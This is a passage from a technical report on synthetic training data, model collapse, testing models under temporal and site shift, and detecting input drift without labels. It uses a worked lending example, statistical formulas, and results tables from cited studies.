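4. The student trained on the articles, then on the pairs of answers mixed with general examples.

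The table gives accuracy on questions about 542 new facts, compared with leaving the student unchanged and putting facts in its prompt.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | 63.32% | 57.73% | 53.73% |
| Training on synthetic accounts | 73.67% | 64.92% | 79.07% |

Simpler fine-tuning on the same synthetic data did no better than prompting, so the pairs of good and bad answers seem to matter. The trained models did best on questions about an event's consequences but were worse than prompting at recalling exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt fixed the recall problem.

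Training on the events alone damaged other abilities. Llama's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 22.79% to 13.95%. With general examples mixed in, the score was 24.83%.

Most of these facts were additions, whereas an outdated model needs existing facts replaced. Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama on 100 changes to existing facts. It then correctly answered 76% of new questions affected by the changes, but only 10% of questions that the changes should not have affected. Adding synthetic examples of unchanged facts raised the second figure to 52%, close to the 54% Llama scored without any training on the changes.

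The method gets its facts from outside the teacher, so the teacher's training cutoff matters less. The teacher still relies on what it learned earlier to work out what follows from an event. When the events are fictional, its reasoning can't be checked against a real outcome.

*AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well talkie can be updated with 1,000 facts from the 1930s to the 2020s. One copy of talkie, the teacher, is given a supporting passage, and a second copy, the student, is trained with a forward KL objective to give the same answer without the passage. Separate questions check whether the student retains facts from before 1931.

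### Model collapse

A second problem arises when each model trains on the output of the one before. Suppose 1% of real cases belong to some category, and a developer draws a random sample of 100 cases. The chance that the sample contains none from the category is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If a category is missing from a sample, and the next model learns only from that sample and copies its frequencies exactly, that model never produces the category. Neither does any later model trained only on its output.

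Repeated sampling makes the loss more likely. The chance that the category has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 99% in the long run. Its expected share stays at 1% in every round, but its actual share varies randomly until it reaches 0% or 100%. The category therefore has a 1% chance of ending at 100% and otherwise disappears. Larger samples make this category less likely to disappear, but rarer ones can still be lost. A sample of 10,000 also has a 37% chance of missing a category that makes up 0.01% of cases.

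*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) made this problem widely known as model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and the output becomes less varied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three causes of the errors that build up: finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and training that fails to find the best available model. The calculation above includes only the first. The damage can be hard to notice because language models stay fluent while losing facts, as *SynthSentry* (2026) notes.

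### Keeping the real data

The calculation assumes that each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. In *Is model collapse inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers can instead keep the real data and add synthetic data to it.

Estimating an average shows why this helps. Suppose every round produces n records with variance v. If each round replaces the one before, it adds v/n to the variance of the estimate, which reaches 100v/n after 100 rounds. If the developer keeps everything, the batch in round t is only 1/t of the pooled data, so its random error moves the estimate 1/t as far and adds only v/(nt²). The total is then

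(v/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < (π²/6)(v/n) ≈ 1.64 v/n

The variance stays below 1.64 times that of the first estimate, no matter how many rounds follow. Rare categories are also safer because any case in the original sample remains in every later training set, although a category that the original sample missed does not come back.

According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), Barzilai and Shamir showed in 2025 that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for a Gaussian distribution if synthetic data fully replaces real data, but finds that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. A small share of real data does not guarantee good results, however. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors still built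 up when 10% of each round's data was real.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as an error much larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model can collapse even if its error eventually stops growing.

Changing the training objective may also delay collapse. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports on a method that gives less weight to words the model already predicts with high confidence. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times the proportion of synthetic data before collapsing.

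### Old content without collapse

Research on collapse usually measures how far a model moves from one fixed distribution of real data. Keeping the original data in the training set holds the model close to that distribution, but doesn't account for changes in the world since the data was collected. If the real data consists of articles from 2024 and a town elected a new mayor in 2025, every generation of the model will name the old mayor. Each round of synthetic articles also adds copies of the old name, which any newer articles would have to outweigh.

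The lender's figures show how much error can remain. A standard distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the lender's source data and current data it is

½(0.24 + 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.06) = 0.30

A generator that avoided collapse completely could have a distance of zero from the source data, but it would still be 0.30 away from the current data in every generation.

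New categories are an extreme case. If a kind of loan did not exist when the lender collected its source data, a sample of 100 from that data is certain to miss it, and adding more real data from the same period would not help.

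## Testing a model across time, place and subgroup

A random split of the source data cannot show how a model will perform on newer records, because the training and test records come from the same period. To test how a model performs when the data change, a developer has to hold back a specific group of records, such as the latest ones or all those from one hospital.

| Split | Test records | What a low score can reveal | What remains untested |
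|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Same period, places and groups as the training data | Overfitting, or a generator gap if the training data is synthetic | Any difference between the source data and the data in use |
| Chronological | Later than all the training data | Change over time | Changes after the last test record |
| Held-out site | From a hospital, branch or region that supplied no training data | Differences between places | Change over time, if all sites supplied records from the same years |
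| Held-out subgroup | From a group left out of training | Failure on unfamiliar kinds of people or cases | Change over time within familiar groups |

The lender's model scores 90% on real records from the source period and 60% on current ones. Testing it on a held-out branch would have given the lender an early warning if the same industries had already begun to decline there, because the model would have scored lower. If those industries were still growing there, it would have scored 90% again. Testing at another site can substitute for testing at a later date only if the change reaches that site first.

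A low score is hard to explain when the test data differ from the training data in several ways at once. The Korean study of colorectal cancer tested its models on the latest patients at a fourth hospital, so its results may reflect differences between years as well as between hospitals.

### Dating the test data

A model trained on synthetic data must be tested on real records that are later than both the source data and the date of generation. Suppose the lender's source data ends in 2023 and its generator produces the training rows in 2025. Records from 2024 are later than the source data, but the lender may already have used them to choose between generators or adjust their settings. If the generator is a language model, it may have learned from text written in 2024, possibly including the test records. The lender will also use the model from 2025 onwards, so a test on 2024 records would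 understate how out of date the training data will be when the model is in use.

The developer has to divide the real data by date before fitting the generator. If the lender fitted its generator to every year and then sorted the synthetic rows by date, the early rows could contain information from later years.

The number of test records matters too. With 400 real records from each period, the standard error of the lender's time gap (roughly, how much it would vary from sample to sample) is

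√(0.9 × 0.1/400 + 0.6 × 0.4/400) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

That is precise enough to detect a gap of 30 points, but not a gap of 3. Recent records with known outcomes are also scarce, because a borrower may take years to repay.

Developers also use a validation set to choose between versions of a model before the final test. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* compared ways of dividing data between training and validation, with the test data always later than both. Splitting the earlier data at random gave better test scores than training on the oldest part and validating on the newest. One reason is that the chronological split withholds the most recent records from training, and those are the most like the test data. However, the random split gave less stable results, and a revised chronological split performed about as well with more stability.

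### Measures of change

The table compares the lender's model, which follows A (work in a growing industry), with one that follows S (repayment of an earlier loan).

| Measure | Follows A | Follows S |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on source-period data | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy on current data | 60% | 80% |
| Drop over time | 30 points | 0 points |
| Current accuracy as a share of a retrained model's | 75% | 100% |
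| Worst-group accuracy on source-period data, grouped by A and label | 0% | 80% |
| Worst-group accuracy on source-period data, grouped by S and label | 90% | 0% |
| Calibration error on source-period data | 4.5 points | 0 points |
| Calibration error on current data | 31.6 points | 0 points |

The drop in accuracy between the two periods is the simplest measure, but it favours models that were inaccurate to begin with. A model that guessed at random between two classes would score 50% in both periods and show no drop. Reports should therefore always give the accuracy on current data beside the drop.

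Accuracy can also drop because the later cases are harder for any model. To allow for this, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, divide the old model's accuracy on the later period by the accuracy of a model trained on that period. In one of their experiments, a model that classified school portraits by gender fell from 99% accuracy to 77% around 1970, but the ratio was about 90%. Models trained on the later portraits must therefore have averaged about 86%, so more than half of the 22-point drop came from harder portraits. The lender's ratio is 60/80, or 75%. Calculating the ratio requires enough labelled recent data to train a new model, so it is useful for studying past drift rather than predicting future drift.

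Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any of several groups. Grouping applicants by A and by whether they repaid gives four groups. One contains people who repaid but did not work in a growing industry, and a model that follows A is wrong about all of them. The lender could have found this in source-period records, before anything changed. But the model that follows S does just as badly when the groups are based on S. The measure shows how much a model relies on a feature, but someone still has to judge which feature is likely to become outdated.

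Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the model following A has learned the synthetic data perfectly. This model is slightly overconfident on source-period data and severely overconfident on current data.

### Benchmarks of natural shift

A benchmark of natural shift uses differences that arose in the world, rather than noise or blur that researchers added. WILDS (2021) collected many such shifts, and Wild-Time (2022) focused on change over time. According to *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025), Wild-Time covers images, intensive-care records and text. Its image tasks include Yearbook, the portrait task above, which trains models on portraits from before 1970 and tests them on later ones.

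Iovine and colleagues reran two of the Wild-Time tasks with a new model for each year. The table gives average accuracy for three training methods. Synaptic Intelligence is a method for learning from new data without forgetting old data.

| Task | Method | Same year | Later years | Share of a retrained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Ordinary training | 31.9% | 25.7% | 74.6% |
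| Satellite images | Fine-tuning on each new year | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% |
| Satellite images | Synaptic Intelligence | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% |
| Yearbook | Ordinary training | 94.7% | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| Yearbook | Fine-tuning on each new year | 95.4% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Yearbook | Synaptic Intelligence | 93.8% | 90.9% | 96.2% |

The special methods made little difference to accuracy in later years. The Yearbook averages also don't show periods of low accuracy. With ordinary training, the lowest score in later years was 70.3%.

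Iovine and colleagues also count how many years pass before the ratio falls below a chosen threshold. For fine-tuning on satellite images, the average was 5.1 years with a threshold of 0.6, which counts a model as reliable even if it is only 60% as accurate as a new one. A stricter threshold would give a shorter period.

*Drift Happens* uses a fuller design. For each of a series of dates, it trains a separate model on all the data up to that date, then scores every model on every period. Readers can use the resulting grid to compare models of the same age or follow one model as it gets older. The study applied this design to Yearbook, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025.

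On the abstracts, most models lost only about 3 points of AUC on later years, whereas Wild-Time reported a drop of roughly 20% on a related task. Differences in the tasks and measures may explain some of this gap. However, the newer study also built its models on RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned much of the later vocabulary, so a model with a training cutoff of 2005 could draw on words from later years. This makes the measured loss over time smaller than it would otherwise be, as does using a pretrained generator that is newer than the test data.

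For tabular data, TableShift (2023) tests models on domains they were not trained on, while TabReD (2025) tests them on later records. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* compares TabReD's chronological splits with shuffled versions of the same data. Methods that predict from the most similar training records did very well on shuffled data but much worse on later records. Simple neural networks were less affected. A developer who chose a method based on its results on shuffled data could therefore pick the wrong one.

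### Whether the best model stays the best

Researchers often plot each model's score before a shift against its score after it. When the points lie close to a rising line, the model that did best on old data is also likely to do best on new data. The effective robustness measure in the ImageNet experiments above relies on such a line. However, *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier studies found positive, negative or no correlation, depending on the type of shift.

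In their own experiment, the pattern weakened as the shift grew. They tested 40 segmentation models, all trained on the Cityscapes collection of street scenes. Scores on ordinary Cityscapes images predicted scores on real images taken in India or in fog reasonably well, but predicted scores on night images poorly.

In *Drift Happens*, the Yearbook models that were most accurate on portraits from their own period lost the most accuracy on later ones. Two convolutional networks, which detect local patterns anywhere in an image, averaged about 92.8% on portraits from the end of their training period and 79% on later ones. A small network without that ability fell from 69.3% to 62.3%. The paper concludes that accuracy at the time of training does not predict robustness, meaning a small drop in accuracy. But the convolutional networks were still about 17 points ahead on later portraits. More accurate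 models can lose more and still stay ahead if the line relating later accuracy to initial accuracy has a positive slope of less than one. On the most distant years, the lead disappeared and all the models were close to guessing.

The lender's case breaks the pattern. The model that follows A is 10 points ahead on source-period data but 20 points behind on current data. This can happen when models rely on different features and the more useful feature becomes outdated. It is less likely when all the models rely on much the same features and some use them better.

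### Intensive-care records in Hong Kong

Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) show how a model's score depends on the age of its training data. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, they used records of 107,653 admissions to 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong between 2008 and 2019. They trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients admitted in 2018. The models used CatBoost, which combines many decision trees.

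The model trained on 2008 data predicted death with an AUC of 0.852. The AUC generally rose with more recent training data, but it was highest with 2013 data, at 0.881, compared with 0.878 for 2017 data. The average error in predicting length of stay fell more steadily, from 2.72 days with 2008 data to 2.62 days with data from 2016 or 2017.

All the models were tested on the same 2018 patients, so harder cases that year cannot explain the differences between them. Those differences could come from the age, size or quality of the training data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 2013 data prepared a model especially well for 2018, but its advantage over the 2017 data was less than 0.003 and could be chance. The decline over the full period was modest. The model trained on ten-year-old data kept about 93% of the advantage over random guessing achieved by the model trained on the previous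 year's data.

The study also reports an AUC of 0.907 from a random split. Some or all of the difference between 0.907 and 0.878 could come from the random split's larger training set rather than from the passage of time. The random split used about 86,000 admissions for training, whereas a single year had fewer than 10,000 on average.

APACHE IV, a scoring system that Hong Kong has used since 2007, also ranked patients in these hospitals well, with an AUC of 0.875, but was miscalibrated. It overestimated deaths between 2008 and 2018, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to advances in care.

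AUC ranged from 0.944 for patients aged 25 or under to 0.836 for those over 85, and from 0.905 at one hospital to 0.854 at another. The researchers trained and tested a separate model within each group, so the differences show that deaths were harder to predict in some groups than in others. The results don't measure how a model would perform at a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

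All of these models were trained on real records, but a researcher could plot the same kind of curve for synthetic training by fitting a separate generator to each year's records.

### Synthetic records with dates

Kwon and colleagues used their Seq2Synth benchmark to show that pooled checks can miss errors in particular periods. They also tested whether such checks identify the generators that best reproduce change over time. The benchmark covers 13 datasets, though not all eight generators could handle every dataset. On seven core datasets, they ranked the generators by pooled similarity and by four measures that account for time.

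| Measure | What it compares | Average rank correlation with pooled similarity | Pairs of generators in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Whether dates are unique, regular and within range | 0.36 | 36% |
| Longitudinal | How each customer's or patient's values change between records | 0.46 | 30% |
| Structural | Numbers of records per customer and links between tables | 0.53 | 27% |
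| Cross-sectional | The mix of values within each time interval | 0.80 | 13% |

A generator that looks best on pooled data is therefore a reasonable guess for reproducing the mix of records in each interval, but a poor one for producing valid dates. Low correlations don't prove that the time-based rankings are better, because the measures capture different properties. A more direct test is to train a model on the generator's synthetic data and check whether it can predict later real records.

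In Kwon and colleagues' chronological test, described earlier, data from the best generators led to AUCs of 0.924 and 0.869 on two sets of mortgage records. Shop sales were harder to predict, and the best predictions explained 58% of the variation in sales in one dataset and 52% in the other. One generator's data led to predictions far worse than always guessing the average.

The scores for one of the mortgage datasets, from Fannie Mae, show how little the pooled check can reveal.

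| Generator | Pooled similarity | AUC on later real records |
|---|---|---|
| RGCLD | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| ClavaDDPM | 0.900 | 0.502 |
| RelDiff | 0.899 | 0.924 |
| RDBDiff | 0.876 | 0.781 |
| RCTGAN | 0.860 | 0.702 |
| RTF | 0.854 | 0.852 |
| SDV | 0.814 | 0.913 |

ClavaDDPM and RelDiff had almost the same similarity scores, but a model trained on data from one did no better than guessing, while a model trained on data from the other had the highest AUC. SDV had the lowest similarity and the second-highest AUC. The chronological test did not include a model trained on real data. Kwon and colleagues did make that comparison in a separate test with random splits of the same mortgage records, where the best synthetic data gave an AUC of 0.658 and real data gave 0.685. That test used less of each borrower's history as input, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table.

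### Generated test data

When real data from the new conditions is scarce, a developer can generate test data instead. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called 3S, short for "synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing".

1. The developer fits a generator to real test records.
2. The developer chooses one or more variables and gives them a new distribution, for example by making the average patient older.
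3. The generator fills in the other variables to match.
4. The developer scores the model on the resulting records, then repeats the process with larger and smaller shifts.

In step 3, the relation between the chosen variables and the rest stays as it was, so the shifted distribution is

p(other variables | chosen variables) × new p(chosen variables)

Choosing all the inputs gives a covariate shift, and choosing the label gives a label shift.

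Real test records can be reweighted to match new conditions, but the results are noisy when few records resemble those conditions. For example, a test set might contain only a handful of elderly patients from a minority group. A generator can instead use patterns from the whole dataset to produce more of them. Van Breugel and colleagues found that testing on such synthetic records estimated performance on small groups and under plausible shifts more accurately than using real test data alone. They fit several generators and use the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty, though this misses errors that all the generators share. If the same generator also produced the model's training data, the scores could be inflated, as described earlier.

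A generated shift can include only changes that the developer specifies or the generator has learned. Van Breugel and colleagues exclude concept drift from their work, and the lender's example shows how much that leaves out. Suppose the lender fits a perfect generator to source-period records and uses it to test the model that follows A.

| Simulated change | Accuracy on generated data |
|---|---|
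| More or fewer applicants in the industries that were growing | 90% |
| More or fewer applicants who repaid an earlier loan | 90% |
| More or fewer applicants who repay | 90% |
| A and S disagree as often as they do now | 85% |

Even the fourth test, which uses exactly the right inputs, misses most of the drop to 60%, because it keeps the old relation between inputs and repayment.

The lender could also use the formula to choose A and the label together, specifying that they match only 60% of the time. The generated test would then give the correct answer of 60%. But the lender would first have to suspect that A was becoming outdated and supply the figure. Such a test is useful for working out the consequences of a suspected change, but it can't replace recent data for discovering one.

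Generators trained on broad collections can produce more of the shift in conditions themselves. Loiseau and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on Cityscapes images to turn maps of labelled regions into street scenes. They then reused the Cityscapes maps and added phrases such as "in night" or "in snow" to the prompts. Each generated image came with its correct labels, and the method needed no real images of the new conditions. They scored the 40 segmentation models on these images and on real ones, and the table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores.

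| Condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 |

At night, the correlation with generated images was more than twice that with ordinary Cityscapes images. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable result. When the researchers used the generated images to adjust the models' confidence, calibration on real images improved for more than 90% of models in each of the four weather and lighting conditions and for 72.5% in India, although adjusting with real images worked better.

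This is good evidence that a generator can represent conditions missing from the developer's own data. Although the generated Indian streets kept the layouts of the Cityscapes scenes, SDXL's images predicted which models would do well on real Indian streets. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the scores were accurate, so a developer could use the images to choose a model but not to tell how well it will work. Stable Diffusion could draw snow and darkness because it had learned from pictures of them, but it could not have drawn a type of vehicle that appeared after its training unless someone described the vehicle in terms covered by its training data.

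Some generators learn how data changes. In *NeurBench*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025) test database software that uses machine learning, for example to predict where a record is stored. They argue that real drift "only reflects what has happened" and cannot cover more severe changes in the future, so they train one model on a snapshot of the data, such as film ratings from 2013, and a second on how the data changed over several years. Together the two models can generate drift of any requested size, given as a number from 0 to 1 based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions.

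This lets a developer test a model against more drift than has yet occurred, but only drift of a kind already seen in past data. *NeurBench* also deliberately preserves correlations, such as highly rated films tending to have more ratings. That is realistic if those correlations last, but it excludes the kind of change that harmed the lender's model.

The size of a drift is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses. The change from the lender's source data to its current data, counting inputs and labels together, measures only 0.09 on *NeurBench*'s scale, but it lowers the model's accuracy by 30 points. If the share of applicants who repay had instead risen from 50% to 83%, with A and S as reliable as before, the drift would also measure 0.09, and the model would still be 90% accurate.

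## Detecting changed inputs without labels

A lender has an applicant's details long before it learns whether that person repays. Detectors that work without labels compare the details of recent applicants with those of earlier ones and raise an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. An alarm is evidence that the input distribution has changed, not that the model has become less accurate.

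### Choosing a reference and a window

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, describe four steps that most such detectors share:

1. Choose a reference sample of older inputs and a window of new ones.
2. Summarise each sample, for example as a histogram.
3. Calculate a statistic that measures the difference between the two summaries.
4. Compare the statistic with a threshold.

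The threshold often comes from a two-sample test, which estimates how large the statistic tends to be when both samples come from the same distribution. Some tests use a formula for this, while a permutation test pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates the statistic for each split. If the developer raises an alarm only when the original samples give a larger value than 95% of the random splits, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% when the distribution hasn't changed.

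The reference data can stay fixed or move forward with the window of recent inputs. A moving reference works for sudden changes but can miss slow ones, because each month may look almost the same as the month before. A fixed reference can catch slow changes because the small differences add up. But if it covers only the summer, it may cause an alarm every winter, so it should cover a full year or the same season as the new inputs.

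Enlarging the window makes the results more reliable but delays warnings. The window's position also affects the result. Suppose a shop attracts different customers during a sale and its usual customers return afterwards. If the reference ends and the window begins halfway through the sale, both samples contain the same mix of customers and the test finds no change. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that apparent drift depends partly on how the developer divides the data. It adds that developers can rarely check whether an alarm was correct, because real data does not come with a record of when drift occurred.

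### Testing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the values of one numerical feature. If F(v) is the share of a sample with a value of v or less, the statistic is

D = the largest value of |F_new(v) − F_reference(v)| over all v

Suppose 30% of the reference applicants are aged 30 or under, compared with 45% of the new ones. The KS statistic, D, is then at least 0.15. With 200 applicants in each sample, the threshold at the 5% significance level is about 0.136, so the test flags a change. The KS test is quick and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires values with a natural order, so it does not suit a feature such as whether someone applied online or by phone.

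With very large samples, the test also detects changes that are too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the share of men among a bank's 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, is only 0.15%. The paper suggests also calculating an effect size, which is the change divided by the feature's standard deviation in the reference, and ignoring changes with an effect size below 0.1. Here it is 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, however many customers the bank has.

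Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI). The developer divides a feature's values into bins and compares the share of records in each. If q is a bin's share of the reference and p is its share of the new data, then

PSI = the sum of (p − q) ln(p/q) over all bins

The PSI works for categories without a natural order. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that this rule ignores the sample size and the number of bins, and that the index becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one sample but not the other. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that a sparsely filled bin can also dominate the total. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this because it cannot exceed ln 2, but it is less sensitive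 to change.

Neither method would detect a change in the correlation between the lender's features A (work in a growing industry) and S (repayment of an earlier loan) if the lender tested them separately, because each is still "yes" for half of applicants. Hinder and colleagues tested the KS method on artificial data in which only the correlation between features changed, and the method did little better than chance.

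### Testing features together

A and S agree for 74% of applicants in the source data but only 56% in the current data. To test this change, the lender can divide it by its standard error. With 200 applicants in each sample, the result is

z = (0.74 − 0.56) / √(0.65 × 0.35 × 2/200) ≈ 3.8

where 0.65 is the average of the two shares. Chance alone takes z beyond 1.96 in either direction in 5% of tests, and as far as 3.8 in only about one test in 6,000.

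The lender could also calculate the PSI over the four combinations of A and S. It would be about 0.14, which counts as a small change under the rule of thumb, although the model's accuracy has fallen by 30 percentage points.

Both calculations require the lender to think of checking this pair of features. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a more general test that compares whole records. It uses a kernel, a function that gives a similarity of 1 to identical records and values closer to 0 to records that differ more. The statistic is

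MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel out, apart from noise. For the lender, suppose the kernel gives 0.5 to applicants who differ in one feature and 0.25 to those who differ in both. Then

MMD² = 0.5769 + 0.5634 − 2 × 0.5661 = 0.0081

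so MMD is 0.09. More generally, if applicants who differ in one feature have a similarity of r, and those who differ in both have r², MMD is 0.18 × (1 − r), where 0.18 is the drop in agreement. If r is close to 1, the kernel treats all applicants as nearly identical and the signal almost disappears. A poor choice of kernel can therefore hide a large change.

MMD is also slow on large datasets because it compares every pair of records, and a permutation test repeats the calculation many times. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), Tan, Shih and colleagues divide the data into batches instead. They measure the distance from each batch of training data to a batch of reference data and to a batch of new data, then test whether the two distances differ on average. With 50 batches, this takes roughly 50,000 times less computation than a test on the full samples with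 1,000 permutations.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) ran an approximate version of MMD on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They inserted artificial drift, and in the stronger settings the test detected 80.4% of it with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The test became unreliable when the drift affected fewer than 0.6% of rows. It also covered a label column that the researchers had constructed, so these figures may overstate what it could detect from inputs alone.

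Another general method is to train a classifier on half of the combined data to tell old records from new ones, then test it on the other half. If its accuracy is significantly above 50%, the two samples differ. In the lender's case, the best rule is to guess "old" when A and S agree and "new" when they disagree, which is right ½(74% + 44%) = 59% of the time. With 200 applicants in each sample, training uses half of the 400 and leaves 200 for the test, so z is only about 2.5.

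The type of classifier matters too. A logistic regression that adds up separate effects of A and S would stay at 50%, because neither feature differs on its own. When Hinder and colleagues changed only the correlation between features, logistic regression was close to random guessing, while a random forest did well on one of two such datasets. The classifier method also identifies the records that look most unlike the old ones, which can help a developer find out what has changed.

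### Comparing images and text

To detect changes in images or text, developers usually compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each input. Similar content tends to have similar embeddings, even when the raw inputs differ. For example, moving the camera slightly changes most of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph. Text has no fixed set of features, and two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing any words. Developers can also compare a classifier's output probabilities.

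*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an influential early comparison of detection methods on two sets of small images, handwritten digits and photographs of objects. It altered the test sets in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The table shows the share of these shifts that each method detected, by number of new images.

| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
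|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel, with KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| All pixels together, with MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Embeddings from an untrained network, with MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| A classifier's predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| A classifier's probabilities, with KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Old and new images, with a trained classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The probabilities worked much better than the predicted classes, and the lender's data shows one reason. A model that follows A predicts repayment for half of applicants in both periods, so the proportions of the predicted classes do not change. But if the model has learned the synthetic data perfectly, it is about 99% confident when A and S agree and 83% confident when they disagree. The share of highly confident predictions therefore falls from 74% to 56%, which a test on the probabilities can detect.

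Many of the shifts were severe, so these detection rates may not apply to gradual changes in real use. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected slight noise only 10% of the time.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested newer software on a natural shift between collections of aerial photographs. On one pair of collections, a classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Detection generally improved as the window grew from 16 to 64 images. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up squared differences across the whole distribution, did well even with 16 images; KS uses only the largest difference. The Hellinger distance rarely detected the shift in small windows. The paper measured detection rates only on shifted images, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%. The results also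 varied with the classifier and the collection, which makes it hard to recommend one test for all images.

An embedding can leave out the information that has changed. If a model was trained on synthetic images with plain backgrounds, its embeddings may contain little information about backgrounds, so a test on them could miss a change in the backgrounds. Testing more than one representation reduces this risk. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies KS to a classifier's scores and MMD to its embeddings, because the embeddings can change while the distribution of scores stays the same.

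### Why the reference should be real data

A developer who trained a model on synthetic data might also use that data as the reference, since it is already available. But the detector would then respond to the generator's errors as well as to drift. In the lender's synthetic data, A and S agree 77% of the time, compared with 74% in the source data. The table shows the z values the lender should expect with each reference.

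| Reference | New data | Agreement, reference and new | z with 200 cases per sample | z with 5,000 cases per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Unchanged | 74% and 74% | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic | Unchanged | 77% and 74% | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Real | Current | 74% and 56% | 3.8 | 18.9 |
| Synthetic | Current | 77% and 56% | 4.4 | 22.2 |

The generator's error is too small to detect in a window of 200 applicants, but with 5,000 it would usually trigger an alarm even if the applicant population had not changed. Generating more synthetic rows makes this false alarm more likely. With an unlimited reference and the same 5,000 applicants, z would rise to about 5.

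A synthetic reference can also hide real drift. If the generator had weakened the link between A and repayment, so that A matched the label 75% of the time instead of 90%, A and S would agree in 65% of synthetic rows. With 200 cases, the difference between that and the 56% in current data gives a z of only 1.8, so the lender would probably miss a change that a real reference would reveal.

Real generators make errors of this kind. In *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025) trained classifiers to tell real rows from synthetic ones, using six generators and 11 datasets. They also examined what distinguished the output of TabSyn, a diffusion model, from real census data. Education levels in the real data were whole numbers, but TabSyn also produced fractions. It generated some rare occupations too seldom and did not fully reproduce the relation between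 education and occupation. A drift detector that uses this synthetic data as its reference could raise an alarm for any of these reasons on its first day. Generated photographs could be an even worse reference, since Odunlami and colleagues' network distinguished them from real ones almost perfectly.

The reference data should be real and come from a known period. If the detector uses the model's outputs or embeddings, the reference data should also exclude the model's training examples, because models are often more confident on those.

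Privacy rules may prevent a developer from seeing the source data. The data holder could then run the comparison, or supply totals such as how often A and S agree. The developer could also use the first real inputs after deployment as the reference, but the detector would miss any change that happened before those inputs arrived. If the lender started collecting its reference now, A and S would already agree only 56% of the time, and the detector would treat that rate as normal.

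### False alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate seems strict, but a monitoring system may run it on many features every day. With 14 independent features, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%

or about 15 days a month. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. This keeps the daily risk below 5%, which still allows one or two false alarms a month.

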